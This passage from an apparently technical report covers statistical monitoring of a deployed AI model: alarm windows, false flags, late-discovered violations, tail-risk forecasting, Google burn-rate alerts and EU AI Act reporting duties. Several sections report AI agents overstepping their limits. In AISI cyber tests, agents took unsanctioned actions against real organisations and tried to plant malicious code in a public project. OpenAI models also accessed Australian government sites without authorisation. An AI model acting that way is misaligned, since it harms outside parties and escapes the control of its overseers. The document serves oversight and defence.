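With this critical value, the test would also raise an alarm if a single violation occurred in the first 1,900 conversations. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, found that requiring a minimum number of events before an alarm can increase power and shorten the average time to an alarm without changing the overall risk of a false alarm. Ruling out alarms after only one or two early events leaves more of the permitted false-alarm risk for alarms based on more events.

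MaxSPRT suits a new vaccine, because any side effect is present from the first dose, and it similarly suits a new release of an AI system. Like the other tests that count from launch, it is slow to detect a later change. If the violation rate doubles after 100 normal days, the expected score takes 29 days to reach 3. If the rate doubles after a normal year, the score takes 51 days. Poisson CUSUM is better for faults that may begin at any time.

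The performance of these tests in practice is less certain. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial by Brown and colleagues, who applied MaxSPRT to six years of records from about eight million people. The method detected four of five known drug risks. It raised no alarm for the two control drugs, but two controls are too few to measure the false-alarm rate.

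In an early trial at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a poor baseline made the older whooping-cough vaccine appear to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials before licensing had suggested the opposite. The developers found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rate, and thought better data collection was the most likely cause. An AI operator can make the same mistake by comparing the count from a new, better screen with last year's count from the old one.

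Real surveillance data also arrive in batches. Silva and Kulldorff compared continuous testing with testing at a few planned times, and recommended obtaining data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. An operator with daily screening results would therefore gain nothing by waiting until the end of the month, provided the test accounts for the daily checks.

### When most flags are false

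The calculations so far assume that each recorded violation is real. But when violations are rare, an automatic screen with even a very low false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones.

Suppose the screen flags 90% of violations and 0.1% of harmless conversations. On a typical day it flags 0.9 real violations and 100 harmless conversations, so about 100 of its 101 flags are false. If the violation rate doubles, the average number of daily flags rises from 100.9 to 101.8, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 10. Detecting the doubling from raw flags with 80% power would take about 980 days.

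Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the false-positive rate stays constant for nearly three years. An increase from 0.1% to 0.101% would add one flag a day, slightly more than the doubling does.

An operator can try to correct for the false flags. If $f$ is the share of conversations flagged, $s$ is the share of violations that the screen catches and $\phi$ is its false-positive rate, the violation rate is

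$$p = \frac{f-\phi}{s-\phi}$$

The formula is right on average, but over 28 days in this example its standard error is 2.1 violations a day, twice the rate the operator wants to measure. Uncertainty about $\phi$ makes the error larger.

Human review works much better. If people read all 101 conversations flagged each day and judge them correctly, they confirm 0.9 violations a day. A doubling can then be detected in about two weeks, almost as quickly as with a perfect screen. At two minutes per conversation, the review takes a little over three hours a day.

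The reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, they add one false violation a day to the 0.9 real ones, which nearly doubles the time needed to detect a change. A second reviewer can remove most of these errors by checking only the confirmed cases, about two conversations a day.

An operator with too few reviewers to read every flag can review a random sample. Reading 20 flags a day yields about one confirmed violation every five or six days, and at that rate a doubling in violations takes more than two months to detect.

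### Targeted samples and their weights

Reviewing flagged conversations can't reveal the violations that the screen misses. These violations are extremely hard to find by random sampling because only about one in a million unflagged conversations contains one. If reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged conversations a day for 28 days and find no violations, the upper bound from the rule of three is still nearly 11 missed violations a day.

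Feeding the screen known violations is one way to measure its sensitivity. If it catches 90 of 100, its true sensitivity on examples of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Real violations may be harder to recognise than the test examples, especially if the same people wrote the examples and tuned the screen.

The operator can also sample more heavily where missed violations are more likely. Most screens give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold, so conversations just below the threshold deserve more attention than other unflagged ones. For example, the operator might review three groups of conversations each day for 28 days.

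| Group | Conversations a day | Reviewed a day | Weight | Violations found in 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 101 | 101 | 1 | 25 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All others | 98,899 | 100 | 989 | 0 |

The 26 violations among 8,428 reviewed conversations would suggest a rate of 0.3%, which is far too high because the reviewers looked mainly where violations were likely. To correct this, the operator gives each violation a weight equal to one divided by the chance that reviewers would select its conversation:

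$$\hat N = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{violations found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the selection probability of conversation $i$. The estimate is $25 \times 1 + 1 \times 10 = 35$ violations in 2.8 million conversations, or 1 in 80,000.

Weighting removes the bias, but it can let a single case change the estimate sharply. If the reviewers had missed the one case just below the threshold, the estimate would have been 25. If they had found one violation among the other conversations, it would have risen by 989. The count of confirmed flags is steadier, so it suits daily monitoring better, while the weighted total is more useful as an occasional check for large numbers of missed violations. An operator that changes the screen should run both versions on the same conversations before comparing their counts.

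### Violations in clusters

Rare failures often share a cause. One user may repeat a successful attack fifty times, or one agent may take several harmful actions while working on a single task. The Poisson calculation treats these failures as independent, so it greatly overstates how much the operator has learned.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026 while testing what AI agents could do in cyberattacks on simulated networks. It ran 122 tests with seven models, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one test.

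Of the 122 runs, 10 (8%) had at least one such action. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. The average of 0.16 actions per run (19 actions over 122 runs) is higher than the share of runs that went wrong because some runs had more than one action.

Runs are a better unit to count than actions, because one decision by an agent can lead to many further actions. But the runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the 4% to 15% range. The test was also deliberately permissive, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

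Clustering has a similar effect on an alarm rule. Suppose the violations in the running example always come in groups of three but still average one a day. The operator expects 12 violations, or 4 groups, in 12 days. The alarm at 20 violations now goes off if there are at least 7 groups, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 2.1% to 11%. If the operator counts groups instead, a doubling of the violation rate takes about 36 days to detect.

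An operator can reduce this problem by grouping violations that share a user, a task or a technical fault, and testing whether the number of groups has risen. Clean conversations can be grouped in the same way: if failures depend mainly on the user, 300,000 clean conversations with 20,000 people provide 20,000 independent observations. The total number of violations still matters for measuring harm, since fifty successful attacks by one user can do more damage than one.

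### Violations discovered late

Some violations are discovered only weeks or months after they happen. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

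IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier work. It had begun the review after the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay in notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's own systems had not detected the access either.

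This incident would have been missing from a chart of known incidents drawn on July 1 but listed under June in one drawn on September 1. The most recent part of any such chart is incomplete, so a rolling window that ends today usually undercounts incidents.

Suppose an operator discovers half of all violations on the day they happen and the other half 14 days later. With one violation a day, the latest 7-day window contains 3.5 known violations on average instead of 7. If the true rate doubles, the known count rises to 7, and an operator who compares it with the final count of 7 for a normal earlier week will see no increase.

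The operator can compare windows at the same age, for example by comparing the number of violations it knew about one day after each week ended. It can also divide the recent count by the share of violations it has usually discovered by that age. Leite found that some vaccine systems delay their analysis until the data are more complete, while others adjust for the delay. Neither approach helps much with a violation that only an unusual investigation would uncover, because the operator has no reliable record of how long such discoveries take.

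Late discoveries also complicate sequential tests. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most of these tests assume that data already tested will not change. An operator who adds a June violation to the record in August has changed the data behind every check since June. Recording both the date of the violation and the date of its discovery lets the operator repeat those checks.

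A retrospective search can distort the trend in the other direction. If a company searches its June records more thoroughly than its April records, June will look worse even if the true rates were equal. To compare the two months, the company has to search both the same way.

### Forecasting failures before they occur

If no violations have occurred, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on their rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to do better by measuring how close a model comes to failing. They use a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows a particular behaviour in response. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually pass a single test, but it is much more dangerous than one that never does.

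Their method looks at how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between $\psi$ and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

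For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 1%. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries divides $-\log p$ by 1.5, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous substances and used small subsets to forecast the results of larger ones. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating and grading many answers. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores.

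The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, were much more accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new purposes for it both violate this assumption. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and the forecasts had no margins of error. Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method during deployment, so that operators could update the forecast with recent queries. This would make the forecast less sensitive to changes in use, but they did not test the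 idea.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the reliance on one fixed answer per request. They first showed that repeated attempts reveal many failures that a single attempt misses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when asked each one once, but 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

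To reduce the number of attempts needed, the researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 100 times more likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This is the same idea as with targeted samples of conversations. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts.

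Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase of it. An operator therefore needs to test many versions of each request. The method also requires the model's weights, so customers with only API access can't use it. Errors by the automatic judge affect the results.

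These forecasts can help an operator decide which failures to investigate first. A clean record is stronger evidence that the failure rate is below a stated limit, because the forecasts depend on assumptions about queries nobody has seen yet.

### Acting on a single event

A single event gives a very imprecise estimate of a rate. If one violation occurs in a period, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. An operator can still have good reason to act without knowing the rate.

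Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's data for the first time in 100 days of use, and an investigation will take five days. If the rate is about one case in 100 days, the expected number of further cases during the investigation is 0.05. Suspending the agent's permission to delete files is worthwhile if another case would do more than 20 times as much harm as the suspension. For irreversible losses, this condition is easy to meet. The risk may also be higher than average, because whatever caused the first case could still be present.

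A single event can also undermine a safety claim. Suppose a developer claims that a failure occurs less than once in a billion conversations. If that were true, the chance of seeing even one failure in 28 days of the running example would be at most 0.3%, so the claim would be hard to defend once the operator had confirmed that a failure was real.

After an alert about unusual data transfers, AISI staff found that an agent had tried to put malicious code into a public software project. They stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, without waiting for an estimate of how often the behaviour occurred. AISI later wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention." To act, staff needed to know only that the action was real and that other runs might repeat it.

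If every severe violation triggered a shutdown, a large system would never stay in service. In the running example, a severe violation occurs every day, so the assistant would be useless. The operator should therefore reserve single-event triggers for a short list of events much worse than an ordinary violation, and choose the narrowest response that prevents a repeat. Blocking one tool or account is often enough. Someone should check the event first if that takes only minutes, since nearly all flags from the screen described above are false.

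The operator also has to decide when to lift the restriction. If the agent would use the blocked tool in 2,000 conversations a day, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 150 days without a failure, and the tool would have to be unblocked for that time. Replaying the original task in a sealed test environment is quicker. If the fault appeared in 20% of replays before the repair, and the repair made no difference, there would be only a 4% chance of 14 replays in a row without the fault.

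## Window lengths for accuracy, compliance and rare safety violations

To choose a window length, an operator needs five inputs:

- the normal rate of the behaviour
- the smallest change that matters
- the number of interactions graded each day
- the longest tolerable delay
- the cost of a false alarm

The first two determine how many grades a test needs, and the third converts that number into days. The last two determine whether the operator can accept the result.

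### The sample-size formula

Let $p_0$ be the normal failure rate and $p_1$ the rate that the operator wants to detect. If the normal rate is known exactly, the number of grades needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the distance from the normal rate to the alarm line, in standard errors. It has to be large enough to make false alarms rare. $z_\beta$ sets how far beyond the alarm line the new rate must lie so that chance doesn't often hide the change.

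For a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, counting only changes for the worse, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, the error rate rises from 10% to 13%, and

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.300 + 0.84 \times 0.336}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 840$$

At 200 grades a day, that takes 4.2 days. The next table applies the formula to other changes in the running example.

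| Change | Grades or checks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 89% | 7,250 | 36 days |
| to 88% | 1,860 | 9.3 days |
| to 87% | 840 | 4.2 days |
| to 85% | 320 | 1.6 days |
| Missing disclosures rise from 2% to 2.5% | 6,590 | 6.6 days |
| to 3% | 1,750 | 1.7 days |
| to 4% | 480 | half a day |

The smallest change worth detecting has by far the largest effect on window length, because halving it roughly quadruples the required sample. This is also the input operators are most tempted to guess. One-point sensitivity requires five weeks of data, even if the operator had no particular reason to choose it.

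If the baseline comes from a sample, the test needs more grades. With 28 days of baseline data, detecting the fall to 87% takes about 980 new grades, or 5 days. If the baseline is the same size as the new sample, each needs about 1,770 grades.

### From a sample to a window

The tolerable delay depends on how much harm accumulates before the alarm. A three-point fall in accuracy adds about 3,000 wrong answers a day across the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations, if each conversation counts as one answer. An operator who will accept 40,000 extra wrong answers therefore has about 13 days to detect the fall.

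The cost of a false alarm sets the alarm line. Suppose an investigation takes two people a full day, and the team can spare two working days a year for faults that turn out not to exist. It can then accept one false alarm a year. The procedure from there is:

1. Choose the $z_\alpha$ that gives the acceptable number of false alarms a year.
2. Calculate $n$ and divide it by the number of grades a day.
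3. Round up to whole weeks if weekday and weekend use differ.
4. Add the time that grades take to arrive, and compare the total with the tolerable delay.
5. If the total is too long, grade more answers, settle for detecting only larger changes, or accept more false alarms.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on each other. As the comparison with CUSUM showed, limiting false alarms to one a year requires an alarm line of about 3.0 standard errors for a 1-day window, 2.6 for a 7-day window and 2.2 for a 28-day window. The operator can start with 2.6, calculate the window length, and adjust the alarm line if the result is far from 7 days.

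### Accuracy

The 4.2 days calculated for accuracy are enough for a single test with immediate grades and the same kind of users every day, but few operators meet all three conditions.

Weekly patterns are the easiest complication to handle, because a 7-day window removes them. Suppose the assistant gets 91% of answers right on weekdays and 87.5% at weekends, which averages 90% over the week. A five-day window gives 91% on Friday evening, when it contains no weekend days, and 89.6% on Sunday evening, when it contains two. This swing recurs every week and is nearly half the size of the change the operator is looking for.

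Repeated checks require a stricter alarm line. An operator who recalculates a 7-day average every morning and sets the line at 1.96 standard errors will get several false alarms a year even if the assistant hasn't changed. Moving the line to 2.6 standard errors reduces this to about one a year. The formula then gives a minimum of 1,260 grades, which take 6.3 days to collect, so a 7-day window is just long enough.

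The operator counts the wrong answers among the latest 1,400 and raises an alarm if there are 170 or more. If accuracy falls to 87%, a window that contains only answers given after the fall has an 84% chance of reaching that count.

Late grades add to the delay without changing the window. If grades arrive three days late, the operator gets the first full week of new data ten days after the fall, which is still within the 13 days.

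If the operator could tolerate a delay of only four days, waiting for grades would take up three of them. The operator would then have to detect the change from one day's answers, using the stricter threshold for a 1-day window. That takes about 1,560 grades a day, nearly eight times as many as before. Speeding up grading would be better than grading more answers, because same-day grades would leave four days of data to work with.

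### Detecting a rise in missing disclosures

A program checks 1,000 conversations a day for the required disclosure. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share missing it takes about 1,750 checks, but the operator needs a window of about three days, or 3,000 checks, to recalculate the rate daily and limit false alarms to one a year. Normally, 60 of those 3,000 conversations would lack the disclosure. Setting the alarm at 82 or more gives about one false alarm a year and an 82% chance of detecting the rise once the window contains only conversations from after the rise.

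The checking is automated, so checking more conversations takes little extra work. If the program checked all 100,000, the same rise would be obvious within about an hour.

### Proving that a limit was kept

Detecting a change and proving compliance with a limit are different tasks. Suppose a contract allows the disclosure to be missing from at most 3% of conversations. The operator checks 1,000 and finds it missing from 24. This 2.4% rate is close enough to the usual 2% to raise no alarm. But the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 3.5%, so the operator has not shown that it kept to the limit.

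An alarm starts from the assumption that nothing has changed and goes off only if the data contradict it. To prove compliance, the operator has to start from the opposite assumption, that the rate is at the limit, and collect enough data to reject it. The formula still works, with the limit in place of $p_0$ and the true rate in place of $p_1$. If the true rate is 2%, the checks needed for an 80% chance of success are:

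| Limit | Checks needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,040 | 2 days |
| 2.5% | 7,190 | 7.2 days |
| 2.2% | 41,000 | 41 days |

As with rare violations, the assistant passes reliably only if its true rate is some distance below the limit, and the window length depends on that distance.

If the program checks every conversation, there is no sampling error. It can count the conversations in June that lacked the disclosure and compare that count directly with the limit. The program still has to define which conversations belong to one period.

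### Calendar and rolling periods

For example, a smaller assistant checks every conversation and has a limit of 50 failures. A fault causes 8 failures a day from June 26 to July 5, and there are no others. June and July each have 40 failures, so both calendar months are within the limit, although 80 failures occurred in ten days.

The operator breaches a rolling 30-day limit of 50 on July 2, when the count reaches 56. The count stays above 50 through July 28, more than three weeks after the last failure, because the June failures leave the window only one day at a time. Whoever sets a rolling limit should therefore specify whether this counts as one breach or as 27, one for each day above the limit.

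A monthly limit of 50 can allow 100 failures within a few days, half at the end of one month and half at the start of the next. (In a non-leap year, the 30 days from January 31 to March 1 include days from three months and could contain 150.) A rolling 30-day limit of 50 doesn't guarantee that the monthly limit is met. If 50 failures occur on July 1 and 50 on July 31, no 30-day window contains both, but July has 100. A rolling 31-day limit does guarantee it, because no month is longer than 31 days.

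An operator is also much more likely to exceed the rolling limit by chance. Suppose failures are independent and average 40 in 30 days. The chance that at least one of twelve separate 30-day periods has more than 50 failures is 48%. If the operator recalculates the 30-day count every day for a year, the chance that it exceeds 50 at least once is roughly 80%. Changing a monthly limit to a rolling one while keeping the same number therefore makes the rule stricter.

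*Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who keep online services running, compares rolling windows with calendar periods. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. Google considers rolling windows closer to what users experience, since a user who suffers a large outage on the last day of a month still remembers it on the first day of the next. Calendar periods fit business planning better, but halfway through a quarter managers have to guess how many requests the rest of it will bring.

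Google generally recommends a four-week rolling window, with weekly summaries for prioritising tasks and quarterly reports for planning projects. The window covers whole weeks for the same reason as the 7-day accuracy window. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Measurement Windows* similarly suggests windows of 7, 28 and 84 days instead of 7, 30 and 90 where weekend use differs from weekday use. It adds that results for a calendar period are not available until the period ends. This is true of the final figure, but an operator who counts failures as they occur knows about a breach at the 51st failure.

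A month-to-date percentage is a poor compromise between the two. At 200 graded answers a day, its standard error falls from 2.1 percentage points on the first of the month to 0.4 on the thirtieth, so the readings fluctuate widely at first and then become steadier, regardless of how the assistant behaves.

A rolling period is better for limits meant to protect users, because harm does not depend on the date. A calendar month has the advantage, in a contract with penalties, of giving both sides one final, agreed number. An operator bound by a monthly limit can still track a rolling count internally, which would have let it notice the fault above on July 2.

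### Google's paired alert windows

A four-week window is far too slow to tell an engineer that a service has just failed. In Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, the solution is to run several windows at once and set each alarm by how fast the service is using up its permitted failures. If the target is 99.9%, then 0.1% of requests may fail, and this allowance is the error budget. The burn rate is

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{observed failure rate}}{\text{permitted failure rate}}$$

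At a burn rate of 1, the service uses its whole budget in exactly 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10, it does so in three days.

Google considers and rejects simpler rules before reaching its recommendation. One raises an alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over 10 minutes. It responds quickly, but it could produce 144 alerts a day for a service that still meets its monthly target. A 36-hour window makes alerts more meaningful, and a total outage still triggers one in about two minutes, but the alert then continues for 36 hours because the outage stays in the window.

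A third rule triggers an alert only after the failure rate has been too high for an uninterrupted hour. A total outage is therefore reported no sooner than a mild fault, and uses 140% of the monthly budget in that hour. A single good minute also restarts the hour. An operator who waits for five bad readings in a row before acting has the same problems.

The recommended version pairs each long window with a short one, about a twelfth as long, and raises an alert only if both exceed the threshold. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still going on. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The one-hour average passes the threshold after about five minutes. When the failures stop, that average stays above the threshold for nearly another hour, but the five-minute average drops below it within five minutes, which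 ends the alert.

The next table gives Google's published thresholds. The last column translates them for an assistant that may omit the disclosure from 3% of conversations.

| Response | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Share of 30-day budget used | Missing disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an engineer now | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | 43% |
| Call an engineer now | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | 18% |
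| Open a ticket | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | 9% |
| Open a ticket | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | 3% |

The share of the budget is the burn rate times the long window, divided by 30 days. For the first row, that is $14.4 \times 1/720 = 2\%$, since 30 days have 720 hours.

If a faulty prompt removed the disclosure from every conversation, the first alert would go off after about 25 minutes. If it removed the disclosure from 10% of them, the three-day average would rise from its usual 2% to above 3% after nine hours, and an engineer would find a ticket the next working day.

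These thresholds compare the failure rate with the permitted rate, while the alarm at 82 missing disclosures compares it with the usual rate. The difference is small here, at 3% against 2.7%. If the contract allowed 10%, Google's rule would not flag a rise from 2% to 8%, which the operator would surely want to know about.

### Where the thresholds stop working

Google designed these windows for high-traffic services where the monitoring system counts every request automatically. At 1,000 disclosure checks a day, a five-minute window contains three or four. If the disclosure were missing from half of all conversations, the failure rate in such a window would often fall below the alert threshold by chance, and the alert would switch on and off. Checking every conversation solves the problem by putting about 350 in each five-minute window.

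Accuracy is harder to monitor because people do the grading, so there are few grades. Suppose the operator added a 1-day window to the 7-day one and required both to be past the same alarm line. After a lasting fall in accuracy to 87%, the 1-day window would fail to confirm the alarm on more than a third of days. The operator should therefore not let the 1-day window cancel an alarm, though it can still help someone judge whether the fault is over.

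The burn-rate multiples also don't work for a target as low as the assistant's 90% accuracy. A burn rate of 14.4 would require 144% of answers to be wrong. Google notes that with a 90% target, even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour, so the 2% alert could never go off.

Services with few requests have the opposite difficulty. In another of Google's examples, a service with a 99.9% target gets 10 requests an hour and one fails. That failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and would page an engineer. (The 10% failure rate is 100 times the permitted 0.1%, though Google gives the burn rate as 1,000.) Google suggests generating artificial requests, combining related services, or lowering the target if one failure does little harm.

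Artificial requests are equivalent to a probe set. Google warns that they can hide a fault that affects only real users, because their successes lower the overall failure rate. An operator who uses both probes and live traffic should report a separate rate for each.

Google offers the thresholds as reasonable starting points based on its own experience, but publishes no false-alarm or detection rates for them. The thresholds have lasted well. The handbook's *Example SLO Document* (Thurgood, 2018) already used a four-week rolling window, and Google's page for its rewritten *Site Reliability Engineering* still directs readers to the chapter on alerts.

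### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes monitoring and reporting duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. It does not set a measurement window for either duty.

Under Article 72, a provider must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. It must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate the AI system's continuous compliance with the Act's requirements. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 72* sets no sampling rate, window length or interval between measurements.

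The Commission may yet suggest window lengths. Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* reproduces the original version of the article, which required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. Since the amendments of July 2026, the Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency to monitor indicators continuously, with alerts, and to test performance and accuracy regularly. In this report's terms, that means using both a rolling window and point-in-time snapshots.

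Article 73 does contain numbers, but they are deadlines for reporting. As the European Commission's *Article 73* sets out, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates are:

- 15 days for serious incidents in general
- 10 days if a person has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

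All three periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If an incident happens on June 1, a provider who reviews incidents daily learns of it on June 2 and has until June 17 at the latest to report it. A provider who relies on a quarterly audit learns of it on August 20 and has until September 4. Both can meet Article 73. Whether the quarterly audit is "active and systematic" enough for Article 72 is a matter of judgement, because the article gives no figure.

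The reporting rules still affect how an operator should respond to an alarm. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so it need not wait for a window to fill. During an investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Keeping a copy of the faulty version, with its prompt and settings, makes it easier to repair the live system without destroying the evidence.

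Reporting incidents one at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for concentrating on single occurrences with a single cause. The paper mainly concerns AI systems that interact, such as pricing algorithms that push up one another's prices. But a provider of one system has a similar problem if failures too minor to report become more frequent, because only a count over a longer period would show the increase.

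Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which was not postponed.

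Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert interprets both articles as having applied to some Annex I systems since then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives only the later dates for the high-risk rules. The later dates are probably the ones that matter in practice, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements its provider must monitor it against. A provider with a system already in use would be wise to take legal advice before relying on that.

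### Severe violations

The operator needs to review each severe violation immediately to deal with it, and to measure the rate of severe violations over a long window to see whether they are becoming more common.

The sample-size formula underestimates the window needed for severe violations. To detect a rise from one violation a day to two, it gives 9.9 days, while the exact Poisson calculation in the section on rare failures gave 12. The formula uses a normal approximation that needs a few dozen expected failures. The accuracy test has 84 and the disclosure test has 35, but only ten severe violations are expected in ten days.

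Full screening covers 1.2 million conversations in twelve days. The operator should define the window as 1.2 million conversations rather than twelve days, so that the sample size stays the same when traffic changes.

The limit of 20 violations was for a single test. If the operator recounts every day, a limit of 22 keeps false alarms below one a year on average. If the violation rate doubles, a window containing only data from after the change has a 69% chance of reaching that limit. The Poisson CUSUM described earlier detects a doubling in about ten days with a similar number of false alarms, so it is the better alarm if the staff are comfortable with it. The plain count is easier to explain to a manager or a regulator.

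With a second, shorter window, the operator can detect sudden large increases without waiting for 1.2 million conversations. The operator can raise an alarm at six or more violations in a day. At the usual rate, this would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the rate rose tenfold, there would be a 93% chance of an alarm on the first day.

Google's hourly rule would not help monitor this behaviour. About 4,200 conversations take place in an hour, so one violation in an hour is 24 times the usual rate of 1 in 100,000. If the operator treated the usual rate as the permitted one, every violation would exceed the 14.4 threshold for the one-hour window and trigger an alert. The alert would duplicate the immediate review and would not show whether the violation rate was changing.

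When someone discovers a violation late, the operator should recount the windows that included its date.

### Settings for the three behaviours

The following settings fit the running example and produce about one false alarm a year for each main alarm. Another operator would have to recalculate them from its own five inputs. The settings assume that failures are independent, so if failures come in clusters, the operator should count clusters or use a stricter limit.

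| | Accuracy | Required disclosure | Severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | 200 live answers a day, graded by people | 1,000 live conversations a day, checked by a program, or all of them if possible | all 100,000 conversations a day, screened automatically, with people reading every flag |
| Window | latest 7 days | latest 3 days, plus whatever period the rule or contract sets | each event at once, plus the latest 1.2 million conversations |
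| Baseline | 90% correct, from the first 12 weeks, adjusted for the mix of requests | 2% missing for the alarm, and the permitted rate for proving compliance | 1 in 100,000, measured with the same screen |
| Alarm rule | 170 or more wrong out of 1,400 | 82 or more missing out of 3,000 | any confirmed event starts a review; 22 or more in the window, or 6 in a day, signal a higher rate |
| Still missed | most one-point falls, one-day falls of less than about 15 points, and faults that affect few requests | small rises, and disclosures that are present but that users can't see or understand | violations that the screen doesn't flag, and many increases smaller than a doubling |
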